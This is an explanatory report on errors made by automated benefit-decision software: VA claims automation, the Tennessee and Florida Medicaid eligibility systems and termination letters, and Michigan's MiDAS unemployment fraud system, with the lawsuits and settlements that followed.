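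On the letters, VA maintained that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements, and that the law neither sets a minimum number of favourable findings nor says whether they belong in the decision or the letter. That does not answer the auditors' complaint that most claimants did not receive these details in either document. Pension and Fiduciary Service staff had agreed with the findings in March and May 2025. Despite this defence, VA promised in its formal reply to change the letters and decisions by 31 October 2026, on a new automation platform.

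VA dealt with the missing explanations by removing the requirement for a full written explanation from its manual in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their results. The change applied to staff as well as software. The auditors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but they were still concerned that the software cannot recognise a case that needs a longer one, such as one where the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced. They checked 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

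VA also objected to the separate sample of hypertension cases, and asked how the auditors had determined that such claims were "more prone to error". The auditors replied that they had not concluded this. Early tests had suggested a higher risk, so they had sampled these cases more heavily to test it, and VA had raised no concern when they explained the method at the start. VA still had a fair point in asking for a comparison that would help it improve the rules. The audit gives only combined estimates, which don't show whether hypertension claims had more errors than others.

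#### The PACT Act and decisions without people

The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its claims systems. The plan had to describe how VA would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. VA submitted its plan in March 2023 and added to it in December 2024. VA did not disclose in either document that software was already granting survivors' claims with no human involvement.

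VA's defence depends on the word "should" in the principles. In August 2022, a week before the act became law, its lawyers advised that the principles were aspirations and that the act did not prevent VA from paying some survivors automatically. They read the act as requiring only a description of how VA intended to incorporate the principles. Even if they were right, VA's plan did not meet that requirement, because it did not tell Congress about the automatic payments, the practice that the principle most plainly addresses. The auditors recommended that VA consult its lawyers again. VA agreed in principle and reported in March 2026 that it was considering its next steps.

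Automation can get money to a bereaved family sooner, and this software never denies a claim. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation, told Task & Purpose that he supported faster, rules-based processing but wanted human oversight strong enough to spot errors. VA could address that concern by regularly checking a sample of grants against the same standards it applies to staff, without having a person review every grant.

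### Summaries for the people who decide

For most disability claims, VA's software prepares the evidence and an employee makes the decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examines an early version of this arrangement. In December 2021, VA began using software on veterans' claims for higher hypertension ratings. VA chose hypertension because its rating criteria are objective. The software collected blood pressure readings and prescriptions from VA treatment records into a summary sheet. Each sheet included an instruction for the employee to review all the evidence by hand as well, because the software did not search every source.

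The auditors reviewed 30 of the 97 claims completed by May 2022 and 30 of the 86 completed between June and September. According to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023), a news report on the review, 37 percent of the first 30 sheets and 57 percent of the second 30 were deficient. Some sheets had missing or inaccurate readings, left out medication, or gave a reading without its context, such as a visit to the emergency room. The software failed to recognise duplicates, picked up false evidence and missed relevant records.

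Employees reached inaccurate decisions in 16 of the 60 claims. The auditors attributed these mainly to guidance from VA's new automation office that differed from the official manual, although the news report blamed the faulty summary sheets. The guidance covered when employees could decide a claim without a medical examination and how to determine a veteran's "predominant" blood pressure, the most common or prevailing reading, on which a hypertension rating depends. The share of deficient sheets rose between the two samples while the number of inaccurate decisions stayed at eight in each, which fits the auditors' explanation, though samples of 30 are too small to prove it. A better summary sheet would not have corrected most of these errors, because employees were applying the wrong rules.

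VA's internal review had reported 100 percent accuracy for sheets that the auditors found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined, and a project leader conceded that the internal reviewers were not experts in automation. VA's regular quality programme had checked only three of the 183 decisions. By January 2023, when the automation office confirmed the contractor's results, VA had added 56 disability codes to the project and extended it to eight regional offices.

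VA also could not show that the software had sped up claims processing. A technology official acknowledged that any gain might have come from staff giving these claims priority. VA told the auditors that the project was a prototype. It accepted two of their four recommendations, one in part and one in principle, and asked them to close all four, but the auditors kept them open.

VA now uses a tool called Automated Decision Support for this work. Such software can summarise evidence, retrieve medical and service records and request examinations, a VA official told GovCIO Media. Paul Shute, formerly VA's director of benefits automation, explained the tool's purpose to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. He said that about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending went on gathering and understanding the evidence and then providing a decision, and that the decision itself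 was among the quickest parts. He stressed that the tool does not set the veteran's rating and that no existing technology could reproduce the intricacies of a disability decision.

That assurance covers disability ratings, where someone must judge how severe a condition is, but not survivors' compensation, where the software makes the decision itself. Even for disability ratings, if the tool's summary omits a record and the employee does not search for it, a person will make the final decision on incomplete evidence.

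### Speed and accuracy in 2026

VA defends automation mainly by pointing to the number of claims it processes. Margarita Devlin, who runs the Veterans Benefits Administration, told a House committee in spring 2026 that it had processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. It completed another 1.4 million disability claims in the new fiscal year by 22 March. Officials also credited the automated tools with better accuracy. Democrats on the committee were less impressed. Representative Tim Kennedy responded that "Speed does not equal success," according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

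VA's national accuracy rate mixes many kinds of claim, so it cannot show whether the software made decisions better or worse. The War Horse reported that VA had processed 84 percent of claims correctly when judged as a whole, the best result in two years, but the rate had been below VA's target for more than a decade. Representative Steve Cohen, by contrast, wrote to the VA secretary that accuracy seemed to be falling.

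Congress returned to the subject in July 2026, when Thomas testified for the Government Accountability Office. VA had implemented 28 of the 43 recommendations that the office had made since 2021 to improve the disability programme. The number of AI uses that VA reported had grown from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025, though only some of these concern claims. Thomas cited the survivors' audit as evidence of VA's uneven record with new technology. Generative AI could also complicate veterans' appeals, because it is sometimes hard to identify who is accountable for a decision.

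At that point, 80 percent of pending claims were still in the evidence-gathering phase, which Automated Decision Support is meant to shorten, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*. Members of the subcommittee doubted that VA had kept enough staff to check the software's work. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported the department's assurance that it would not replace its claims processors with AI. Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some VA employees had seen the technology produce incorrect information.

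Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, described veterans left without benefits after denials, inaccurate decisions and long appeals, and linked the mistakes to the push for speed. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reported that in September VA lost an attempt to block a whistleblower whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. VA had approved his blog and later let him go. VA's loss does not by itself establish that his data were right.

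Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that a November investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism collected accounts from VA employees, who said an automated tool meant to speed up claims review makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to a denial. These employees work with the claims and are well placed to recognise a bad summary, so their accounts are good evidence that the problem exists. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, or of whether the tool is responsible for a general rise in errors, because VA is also pressing staff to work faster. Answering those questions would require comparing similar claims decided with and without the tool, with reviewers checking them against the original records.

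## Tennessee and Florida: Medicaid eligibility software and the letters it sent

Unlike VA's software for survivors' compensation, which could grant claims but not refuse them, the Medicaid software that Tennessee introduced in 2019 could end a person's health coverage as well as grant it, sometimes without anyone reviewing the case. Two federal judges have since ruled against state Medicaid agencies over how they ended people's coverage, in Tennessee in August 2024 and in Florida in January 2026.

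### Why one failed test does not settle a case

Each state runs its own version of Medicaid under federal rules, and the federal government pays much of the cost, about two-thirds in Tennessee. A low income is not enough to qualify. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), a person must also live in the state, meet a citizenship requirement and fit at least one category, such as child, pregnant woman or disabled adult. Tennessee has more than 40 categories. Their income limits vary, and some also limit savings and other assets.

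Someone who fails the test for one category may therefore pass the test for another. Many disabled people first get Medicaid because they receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for people with very little money. Suppose a man disabled since childhood starts receiving Social Security on his retired father's record, and the new payment puts him over the SSI limit. He loses SSI but can keep Medicaid as a "disabled adult child", because that category ignores his Social Security income. Another category, called Pickle after the amendment that created it, ignores only the cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI. If the agency puts him in the Pickle category by mistake, it will count income it should ignore and find that his income is too high.

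An agency that stops checking a person's eligibility after one failed test will cut off people who qualify in another category. Tennessee's policy was to renew coverage automatically if its records or verified outside sources showed that a person qualified in any category.

### What went wrong in Tennessee

The consulting company Deloitte designed and built the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) for TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme. TEDS collects data from state and federal agencies, applies business rules to them and can often approve an application or renewal overnight. Before the pandemic TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month and 200,000 rechecks prompted by a reported change, such as a new job.

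Thirty-five enrollees sued TennCare's director in 2020, in the case now called *A.M.C. v. Smith*. After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that TEDS had not consistently considered every eligibility category before ending people's coverage.

Many of the errors began when TennCare moved its old records into the new system. TennCare did not properly load the markers that identify disabled adult children and certain disabled widows and widowers until April 2023. Staff could look for the markers elsewhere in the data but did not always do so. Michael Hill qualified as a disabled adult child, but the transfer put him in the Pickle category, and TEDS then found his income too high. The same thing happened to Kerry Vaughn.

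Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, was still receiving SSI, which should have given her Medicaid automatically. In August 2019, TennCare told her that she did not belong to any group it covered, and it rejected two new applications for the same reason. TennCare later backdated her coverage, but by then she had gone two months without it and had avoided treatment she could not pay for.

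TEDS also grouped people into the wrong households. DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so TennCare merged the two and sent her letters to the wrong address. When nobody replied, TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She had to cancel an operation that TennCare had already approved. By the time her coverage was restored, she was pregnant and could not have the operation, and she suffered complications that it would have prevented. TennCare had no way of knowing which other families it had grouped wrongly, and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

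Other faults were in the programming. When TEDS granted parents a temporary form of Medicaid, it failed to extend it automatically to their children, and two of Samantha Turner's three children did not get it. When a hospital reported Elijah Love's birth with both a home and a mailing address, TEDS loaded only the home address. The letter giving him the wrong start date went there, and his mother was left owing a pediatrician $2,647.95.

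Hardly any of these cases involved a misread document. TEDS had the wrong data or lacked the right rule.

The state argued that TEDS was designed to test every category, and that wrong results came from inaccurate data, staff mistakes or defects that did not prevent this testing. Crenshaw replied that TennCare could not separate itself from its software or its workers. His answer is sound, because testing a category without the necessary data does not protect the people who qualify under it. He also found a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the neglected categories were mostly for disabled people.

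### How a code becomes a letter

Benefit software usually writes letters from templates. It attaches a reason code, a short label for the test that the person failed, and the template supplies the standard sentence for that label. TEDS works in much the same way, through a series of if-then statements. For example, if the condition "Termed for Health Coverage" is true, the program adds a fixed paragraph telling the person that TennCare has looked at the facts it holds and that these facts differ between groups.

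The method is cheap and consistent, but the standard sentence leaves out most of the information the software used to reach the result. The letter doesn't show the income figure, household or category unless the template includes them. The "failure to cooperate" codes in Indiana's notices had the same weakness.

A misleading letter to Patrick Guyton in June 2023 gave $914 as the monthly income limit "for the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get", without naming the kind. It listed an income below $914 as one possible ground for a hearing. Guyton's income was above that, so a reader would have concluded that he had no case. But he qualified in two other ways, both with higher income limits. His mother appealed anyway, and TennCare admitted its mistake.

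Every decision letter also contained the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." Hill's sister took this to mean that TennCare had considered him as a disabled adult child. The judge called such assurances untrue and misleading, because TEDS could not reliably assess those categories.

Until December 2022, TennCare's termination letters cited only the entire 95-page chapter of eligibility rules as legal authority. More than 179,000 people received letters with this citation. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, admitted that federal law required a specific citation but said that other system changes had seemed more urgent.

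The letters did not mention two rights. People who sent missing paperwork within 90 days of losing coverage could have it restored and backdated, and those who appealed late could ask TennCare to excuse the delay for good cause. TennCare said it omitted both to avoid encouraging people to wait, but it offered no persuasive evidence that mentioning them would have that effect.

### Appeals that never reached a hearing

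Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ended or reviewed cover. It settled 84 percent in the person's favour without a hearing. Some people presumably won by sending in papers they had missed, so not all of the original decisions were necessarily mistakes. The figure also leaves out everyone who did not appeal on time.

Another 6,706 appeals went to a hearing and 1,502 were withdrawals. The remaining 5,767 people neither won nor withdrew, and got no hearing.

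TennCare screened appeals for a "valid factual dispute", meaning a disagreement that would entitle the person to cover if she was right. If its lawyers saw none, they wrote to ask what mistake she thought TennCare had made, and closed the appeal if her answer did not satisfy them. The state argued that this screening removed only complaints about the law itself, which federal rules allow it to refuse. Samantha Turner's appeal plainly did not challenge the law. She had told the call centre, "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible", and pointed out that TennCare had approved the rest of the family. TennCare closed both children's appeals when it got no reply to its letter, which the family said had arrived after the deadline.

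TennCare did not accept that a letter had never arrived as a good excuse for a late appeal unless its own records supported the claim or the person could explain it further. Johnny Walker lost his cover in July 2019 over a letter that his sister said he never got. TennCare closed his appeal as late, then rejected his new application on the grounds that he fitted no eligibility category. His lawyers wrote to TennCare on 10 October to say that he had received SSI since he was 17, information that had been available throughout, and TennCare recognised its error the next day.

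### What the Tennessee judge decided, and what followed

The court had selected 15 issues to decide for everyone removed from TennCare since March 2019. Crenshaw's detailed reasoning favours the enrollees, at least in part, on nine. His opening summary lists a tenth, on whether letters must explain why a person does not qualify under any category, but his analysis rejects that claim. He held that the state broke the law in its screening of appeals, its blanket legal citation, its silence about late appeals and the 90-day period, and its treatment of undelivered letters.

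The state won several points because the enrollees' lawyers had framed or argued them badly. The lawyers had asked whether TennCare lacked any system for accommodating disabled people, and the judge found that one existed, "even if in name only". He also excluded their expert on disability access, who had relied on material they had picked for him. The lawyers had also selected the personal stories, but TennCare had agreed to most of the facts in them, and Hagan confirmed the main software defects. The evidence cannot show how common the errors were. The judge accepted that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people, and did not estimate how many had wrongly lost cover.

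His opinion decided only that the state was liable. The enrollees wanted the court to restore their coverage until TennCare reviewed each case lawfully, and had not asked for damages. The judge sent the parties to mediation with the remedy undecided, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024). That September, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal. The enrollees' lawyers describe the case as ongoing, with appeals possible, in the Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation*.

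While the case was pending, TennCare began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI had stopped, put specific legal citations in its letters and, in September 2023, added questions about past SSI to its forms. It also replaced wording that had told people they could have a hearing only over "a mistake about a fact". By the time of the ruling, it had not sent a corrected letter to the 5,238 people who had received the old version.

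### Florida: a reason without the figures

The Florida case, *Chianne D. v. Harris*, concerned the letters rather than the software behind them. Families who had lost Medicaid sued in August 2023, and Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled for them on 6 January 2026 in a 273-page decision. According to *Case Explainer*, by the families' lawyers Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), she found that the termination notices "border on the incomprehensible".

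Florida mainly argued that the Constitution does not require a notice to set out individual facts or explain the law. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state contended that the public is presumed to know the law and that anyone who wanted more could ask the call centre or a local office. The argument has some force for the law, which is published, but none for the facts, because a family that knew every Medicaid rule would still not know what income the state had counted.

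The judge ordered Florida to stop ending coverage because of income until its letters gave the household size and income the state had used, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). Recipients can use those two figures to spot mistakes. Suppose that Dana, from the invented case earlier, has two children and earns $1,040 a month, and that the monthly limit is $1,200 for a household of three and $1,000 for two. If the software leaves out one child, her income is over the limit. A letter that gives only "income too high" looks correct to her, since she has no reason to doubt her own payslip. If it also gives "household size: 2", she can see the error without knowing any law.

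Washington County News (2026) reported that Howard regarded some errors as inevitable in a programme of that size, and reasoned that vague notices made eligible people more likely to lose cover because of those errors. Her ruling does not establish how many eligible people lost cover this way. Some people who received an unlawful letter will have been over the limit anyway.

The judge gave Florida two months to send proper notices to about 500,000 people, according to WLRN's *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law* (2026). Florida appealed on 5 February. Law360's *Chianne D. et al v. Weida et al* reported that in March the court refused to pause the order but extended the deadlines for restoring benefits and sending new letters. Law360 put the number of people affected at more than a million, double WLRN's figure.

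### The household error of 2023

Both states were removing people at the time because a national pause had ended. States had suspended annual renewals and most removals from March 2020 to April 2023 because of the pandemic, and then had about a year to recheck everyone.

A state begins a Medicaid renewal by automatically checking data it already holds, such as wage records. If those data are sufficient, it renews coverage without contacting the family. Otherwise the family gets a form and can lose coverage for not returning it. Federal rules require the state to run this check for each person, but many systems ran it for the whole household, so if one member failed, everyone had to go through the paper form.

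The faulty rule affected children most, because their income limits are generally higher than their parents'. If Dana's $1,040 is above the limit for parents but below the limit for children, her children should keep their cover automatically. Under the faulty rule, all three would have to return a form, and the children could lose their cover if the form went missing, even though the state already had proof that they qualified.

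The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, found the fault in several states during an investigation in August 2023, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). The fault would have been hard to find from individual complaints, since a family that lost cover over an unreturned form had no reason to suspect the automatic renewal check that came before it. On 30 August, CMS wrote to every state, telling those with the fault to stop removing affected people over paperwork and to restore their cover retroactively. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the problem, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. Nearly 500,000 people were due to regain cover, the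 American Hospital Association (2023) reported.

### When states share a contractor

A company that builds an eligibility system for one state can reuse much of the design in the next. This saves money, but it can also copy a mistaken rule or a vague letter template into a state where nobody has checked it. Each agency sees only its own cases, so it may treat the fault as local.

It is plausible that this has happened in Medicaid, but the evidence is thin. TDMR's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System*, from an advocacy site, describes Texas's system as similar to Tennessee's and built by the same company. Similar designs can still have different defects, and Crenshaw made no finding about Texas. The spread of the household error does not prove that the states bought the same software, because thirty agencies could have independently misunderstood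 the same federal rule or given different contractors the same wrong instruction.

The state remains responsible for the decision no matter who wrote the code. In Tennessee, the defendant was TennCare's director, not Deloitte, and Hagan had the final say over the design of TEDS. This is fair to people who lose coverage, because they don't have to work out which contractor was at fault. But a judgment against one state does not require another to test its own system, even if the same company built both.

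Federal oversight can close that gap much faster than lawsuits. The Tennessee enrollees waited more than four years for a ruling on liability, and the Florida families more than two. About three weeks after sending its letter, CMS had received 30 admissions of the fault and a promise to restore coverage for nearly half a million people. Its task was easier because the rule was clear and the fault was the same everywhere, but it also asked every state to check, including those where nobody had complained.

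## Michigan, 2013–2015: unemployment claims judged fraudulent by software

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent letters accusing people of lying to get benefits, whereas the letters at issue in Tennessee and Florida told people they did not qualify for Medicaid. The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began operating in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could flag a claim, find fraud, set a penalty and begin collecting the money without any employee looking at the case.

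The software mostly compared records that were already stored as data, so it had few documents to misread. The system failed because a business rule treated an unexplained difference between records as proof of intent to defraud, and because many people learned of the decision too late to challenge it.

### How the software found intent

*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of the process, based on testimony and agency files. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with claimants' statements and sent a questionnaire if they differed. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If no reply came, the software recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency.

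The agency then issued two notices and a list of overpayments. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS generated a demand for the benefits plus interest and a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500 and four times otherwise. If she did not pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Claimants who replied could still be judged fraudulent. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. The listed reasons included "I needed the money", but also reporting net pay instead of gross and not understanding how to report earnings. Certain choices led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant denied giving false information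 intentionally. Claimants could add a written statement, but the software based its decision on the boxes they ticked.

Neither a discrepancy between two records nor a failure to reply is enough to show that someone meant to mislead the agency. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent. A consultant had recommended redesigning the form so that people would not think replying was optional, but the agency's new form did not warn them that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. It also no longer gave the facts behind the suspicion.

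MiDAS also searched claims from the six years before its launch, so it sent questionnaires to the online accounts of many people who had long since found work and had no reason to expect them. The plaintiffs alleged that the agency did nothing else to alert these people. Evidence later showed that the agency had emailed those who had opted for online contact, asking them to check their accounts, though one claimant said the email gave no sign of being important.

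MiDAS also often accused people of fraud based on incomplete data. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, indicate that the data was incomplete because information from the agency's old computer did not transfer properly.

### From a late payment to a $19,910 debt

After leaving Eaton Aeroquip, Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits until March 2014. That year the company made him one payment for work he had done in 2013. The Michigan Supreme Court described what followed in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019).

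In October 2014 the agency sent questionnaires about suspected unreported earnings to Bauserman and Eaton. Both replied that he had not worked at Eaton at the time. On 3 December the agency nevertheless issued two notices, one finding him ineligible for benefits he had received and the other finding that he had intentionally misled the agency. With penalties and interest, he owed $19,910.

He appealed online the next day, but only against the fraud finding, an easy mistake because the agency's two notices had the same title and form number. From January to June 2015 the agency sent him collection notices, and he sent it letters, two of them with Eaton's explanation of the payment. The state's hearing office returned his appeal to the agency without deciding it, and in June the agency took his state and federal tax refunds. The agency withdrew both findings on 30 September, three weeks after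 he sued, and later returned the money.

Eaton and Bauserman agreed about the facts, and the agency had both replies before it decided. Anyone who read the replies would have had good reason to ask when Bauserman earned the money before accusing him of hiding it.

According to Northern Express, another claimant, Martin, reported her part-time earnings by splitting each two-week paycheck evenly between the two weeks. Her employer reported what she had actually earned in each week. If she earned $150 one week and $250 the next, she would report $200 for each, and neither week would match the employer's record, although both totals were $400. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

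The agency found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She cites this as evidence that the agency had averaged her income, the method that Australia later used to calculate welfare debts. The software determined that she had to repay $4,706 in benefits and pay an $18,824 penalty.

### What the 93 percent figure covers

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. The Sixth Circuit attributed this review to the state's Auditor General, but the agency conducted it, so the 93 percent figure is the agency's own assessment of its past decisions.

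It covers only cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that in May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more cases. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that in August the agency announced the final result for more than 62,000 penalties that people had not appealed. It had reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent, and would refund $20.8 million.

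The Auditor General published two audits in 2016. In the first, fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the article overstates the problem when it treats this as a 92 percent error rate for MiDAS. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) adds that the unemployment agency won 21 percent of cases that did not involve fraud, and that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in April 2015. The second audit found that in 2014 the agency had not given people accused of fraud proper notice.

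| Cases covered | Source of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22,427 fraud findings by the computer alone | Agency review, 2016 | 93 percent were not fraud |
| More than 62,000 fraud penalties without an appeal | Agency review, 2017 | 70 percent reversed |
| Fraud findings under appeal | Auditor General, 2016 | 8 percent upheld |
| Other decisions under appeal | Auditor General, 2016 | Agency won 21 percent |
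| Later fraud findings with some human involvement | Claimants' complaint in *Cahoo* | About 50 percent invalid, as alleged |

If the 62,000 cases include the 22,427 from 2016, the agency reversed about 23,000 of the remaining 40,000, or 58 percent. People were probably involved in many of these 40,000 cases, so the rate is broadly in line with the claimants' estimate of 50 percent. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, but more than half of the findings that involved people may still have been wrong.

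Employees had to follow the same branching rules as the software, which the agency called logic trees. These rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply. In some files, an employee opened the case and the software moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, sometimes late at night.

Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed the state money. Kristen Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. If so, the state could fairly ask her to repay the excess benefits, but not to pay the $22,702 penalty it also charged her.

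### Learning of the decision from a missing tax refund

Claimants had 30 days from the notice to appeal, but many never saw it and might learn of the decision only when the state took money from them, often a tax refund. Teddy Broe's employer said that he had left to attend school, and in July 2014 the agency found that he had committed fraud. It sent the notices to an online account that he no longer used because he had a new job. He appealed in April 2015, about eight months after the deadline. The agency rejected the appeal as late and took his refunds in May. It reversed the decision in November.

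Mailed notices did not always reach claimants either. The post office returned Michelle Davison's notice as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency a new address the next month, but the agency never sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 it sent another fraud finding to the new address, which she says she never received. She learned of the debt when the tax authorities diverted her refund, and won a late appeal in May 2017.

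The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause but, as in Tennessee, did not mention this in its notices. It argued that claimants had agreed to keep their addresses current and check their accounts. That is reasonable to ask of someone claiming benefits, and some plaintiffs had been careless. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails, and someone opened Hyon Pak's account on the day his notices appeared. The argument is weaker for people whose claims had ended years earlier, and failing to read an email is not evidence of fraud.

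The fraud finding against Karl Williams dated from June 2012, before MiDAS was in use. He did not appeal until May 2014, when the agency was already taking his wages. The agency and a judge both rejected the appeal as late. In 2017 the state was still taking his wages and called the outcome a "harsh result", according to Michigan Public's *"Harsh result" state says, but some in wrongful unemployment fraud claims waited* (2017).

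### The federal cases

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Department of Labor official told her that fraud determinations "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in early 2017 with a settlement in which the agency agreed to suspend collection on automated findings and review them. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. According to Michigan Advance, the state's food-aid agency says staff still make every decision when its AI tool flags a case.

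Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and contractors for damages. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, which had to assume that their allegations were true, held that the officials could not claim qualified immunity. That doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* and similar rulings had already established the right to a prior hearing. When the officials tried to blame the computer, the court replied that "MiDAS did not create itself". The court dismissed the other constitutional claims against the officials.

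The case returned to the Sixth Circuit in 2023 as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. By then the district judge had refused to let the claimants represent a larger class, and the evidence showed that the four who remained had all finished drawing benefits before the agency accused them. The appeals judges granted immunity to the last two officials, Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey. They reasoned that the agency had sent notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made this unlawful. They did not decide whether the notices were adequate. The long gap before collection therefore helped the officials in court, but people who had not seen the notices had missed the deadline to appeal by the time the agency collected.

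### The contractors' defence

FAST Enterprises built MiDAS by configuring its own software product, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, managed the project. FAST argued that it had only coded rules the agency wrote and had followed instructions in good faith. CSG said it could only advise. Both maintained that employees, not the software, had decided most of the claimants' cases.

Much of the evidence supports them. The agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each proposed decision and that the questionnaire explain the accusation, and the agency adopted neither recommendation. But CSG had also worked on the tender, which called for automatic decisions when someone did not reply. It recommended averaging earnings where no better information was available and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render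 a fraud determination". FAST had promised letter templates that met legal delivery requirements.

In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to end the case against either company. Judge David Lawson found FAST's argument that it had not caused the harm more persuasive than CSG's, but held that a jury could still find both responsible. He rejected the good-faith defence because it protects those who rely on the law as it stands, and Michigan law already required the agency's "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. He did not decide whether the companies were liable, and the claims were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023.

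### The Bauserman rulings and compensation

Bauserman, Broe and Williams sued the agency itself in state court. Michigan law gave them six months to file. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court unanimously held that this period began when the agency took their money, not when it sent the notices. If it had begun with the notices, the time limit could have expired before a person knew there was anything to sue over. Bauserman and Broe had filed in time, but Williams had not, because the agency started taking his wages in May 2014 and he didn't join the lawsuit until October 2015.

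In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided, four to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless another adequate remedy exists. The court found that appeals against individual benefit decisions were not an adequate remedy, because the complaint was about the system that had taken people's property. Two of the dissenters objected that only the legislature can create this right. The third would have kept an older test, and all three would have refused damages under that test.

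The state agreed that October to a $20 million settlement. It covers people who faced wrongful collection after false automated findings of fraud between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). More than 3,000 people share the money, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*, so the average share is less than $6,700 before legal fees.

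That group is small compared with the 44,000 reversed penalties, although one person could have several penalties and the state had not collected money on all of them. Judge Douglas Shapiro gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 and praised the lawyers for winning full compensation for everyone they could represent, "given the limitations set forth by the (Michigan) Supreme Court" (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

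A separate case, *Saunders*, produced a $55 million settlement fund for people whom the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that the state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. Deloitte also built Tennessee's Medicaid system.

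## Australia, 2015–2019: welfare debts calculated from averaged income

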